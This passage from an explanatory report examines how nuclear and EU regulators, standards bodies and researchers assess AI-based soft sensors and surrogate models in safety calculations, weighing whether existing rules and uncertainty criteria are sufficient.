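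The Southwest Research Institute reviewed the NRC's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides for the agency and published its assessment in October 2024. It found possible gaps in 71 guides, many of which assume that a person carries out a test or takes an action. The gap that matters most for soft sensors and surrogates concerns "special computations". Nuclear Engineering International reports that the institute considered the guidance in this area insufficient for judging calculations that use AI.

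The regulations themselves seldom prescribe calculation methods, though they call for physics-based models for emergency core cooling and the fracture toughness of metal. An analyst could argue that a surrogate only speeds up an approved physics code, as the fitted formula did in CSAU's first application. The argument would be much stronger if the analysis included the surrogate's own error. The institute also wants AI systems to recognise inputs very different from their training data and to flag abnormal outputs. A soft sensor needs the same checks when true values are unavailable.

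*AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) reports that an NRC working group has since considered how to respond and prefers technical reports, interim guidance for reviewers, or a single regulatory guide on AI. The group least favours writing new regulations, revising the guides one by one, relying on general AI standards, or doing nothing. Dennis cites the 2000 evaluation and the 2006 review as precedents for judging present uses of AI, so the 14 conditions remain the best available indication of what the agency would ask for. In May 2026, NRC staff were still gathering information for possible guidance on a closely related subject (*Public Meeting on Condition Monitoring*, NRC, 2026).

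The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency had regulators, operators and developers work together through a hypothetical application, an AI system that detects anomalies in live plant data. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the participants recommended setting up a group to write technical guidance on subjects including "uncertainty standards" and validation protocols. They also suggested strict boundaries to keep a system within the conditions it was trained on. If a plant wanted to use AI to justify running closer to its limits, they would also expect separate barriers, such as a physics model that confirms the result. They did not consider an explanation of the model's output sufficient for uses with serious safety consequences. The exercise has no legal force, but the call for uncertainty standards implies that the participants found the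 existing ones inadequate.

### Engineering standards and the EU AI Act

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) committee VVUQ 70 works on procedures for assessing and quantifying the accuracy and credibility of machine learning in engineering models. Its subject is close to what the nuclear participants asked for. ASME standards are voluntary unless a regulator adopts them, as the NRC has done with ASME's pressure vessel code, or a law or contract requires them.

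Functional-safety standards offer little specific help. IEC 61511, the standard for process plants, has no separate procedure for learned sensors. Its parent standard, IEC 61508, advises against using AI to correct software faults at all but the lowest safety integrity level. That entry dates from 2010 and concerns a different use, but it shows how cautious the standard is. A 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, gives guidance, but no requirements, on combining AI with functional safety. It divides AI technology into three categories: technology that existing safety standards can cover, technology that needs additional methods, and technology for which no adequate methods are known.

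The EU AI Act is binding law, but it covers only some of these estimators. It treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water, or a safety component of certain regulated products, including pressure equipment, that need a third-party conformity assessment. A learned sensor that could trip a power station would probably be high-risk, while one that helps a refinery adjust its diesel probably would not. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025, systems that use machine learning only to speed up established physics simulations also fall outside the Act's definition of AI. Many surrogates would fit that description.

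The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and the supplier must state the accuracy and how it was measured in the instructions for use. The Act doesn't require a prediction interval or any particular coverage level. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for this category.

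### Whether the existing rules are enough

The NRC describes its framework as "generally sufficient" for AI, though some areas need clarification. Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues (2023) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory reach a similar view in *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They acknowledge that the rules don't mention AI. But an AI system runs on digital equipment, so it has to meet the requirements for instrumentation and control, which are stricter for functions that matter more to safety. They favour filling gaps with guidance rather than new regulations, which could add uncertainty for developers. The 95/95 criterion supports their case, since it already applies to fitted formulas for critical heat flux and would apply to a neural network in the same way.

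An opinion piece, Fierce Network's *Unregulated nuclear AI is here*, argues that the agency contradicts itself by calling its rules sufficient while admitting that it has written none for AI. It counts four US reactors that already use AI, for purposes including predictive maintenance, fuel-cycle planning and monitoring core temperatures, and quotes a former head of Britain's National Nuclear Laboratory who considers unregulated use dangerous. The article offers little evidence and no example of harm, and its headline is misleading because a plant's licence and quality rules still apply to software that no rule mentions by name. Its concern about core temperatures is reasonable, however, because a display with no formal safety role can still influence how close to a limit operators run the plant.

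The history of on-line monitoring suggests that both sides are partly right. The existing rules kept unproven estimators out of the safety case but did much less to help good ones into use. More than 20 years passed between the first approval of on-line monitoring and its first use in a US licence, and the method that succeeded was the one with the simplest estimate. Dennis concedes that without guidance, applicants and reviewers both find it hard to tell whether an application is complete. A guide could largely solve this, without a new regulation, by specifying how to choose the calibration and test data, whether coverage must hold in each operating regime, and what the plant must do when the inputs become unfamiliar.

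No power reactor in the US appears to rely on a learned estimator for a safety function. Muhlheim and colleagues found in 2023 that every use of AI at nuclear plants was outside the safety systems, and the later cases are consistent with this. The 2021 monitoring method uses averages rather than a learned estimator, the reactor owners' learned method has no approval, and the licensed safety system at Purdue worked independently of the digital twin. EPRI has proposed a statistical method with a physical basis to support licensed power increases, which reconciles plant measurements with mass and energy balances. The NRC issued a draft evaluation of that proposal in 2023.

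Regulators have accepted a soft sensor in a safety function for decades. In some plants designed by Combustion Engineering, computers in the protection system calculate the margin to the boiling transition, which no instrument measures, from the neutron flux, temperatures, pressure and pump speeds. They shut the reactor down if the margin becomes too small. The calculation uses fixed equations and includes an explicit allowance for their error.
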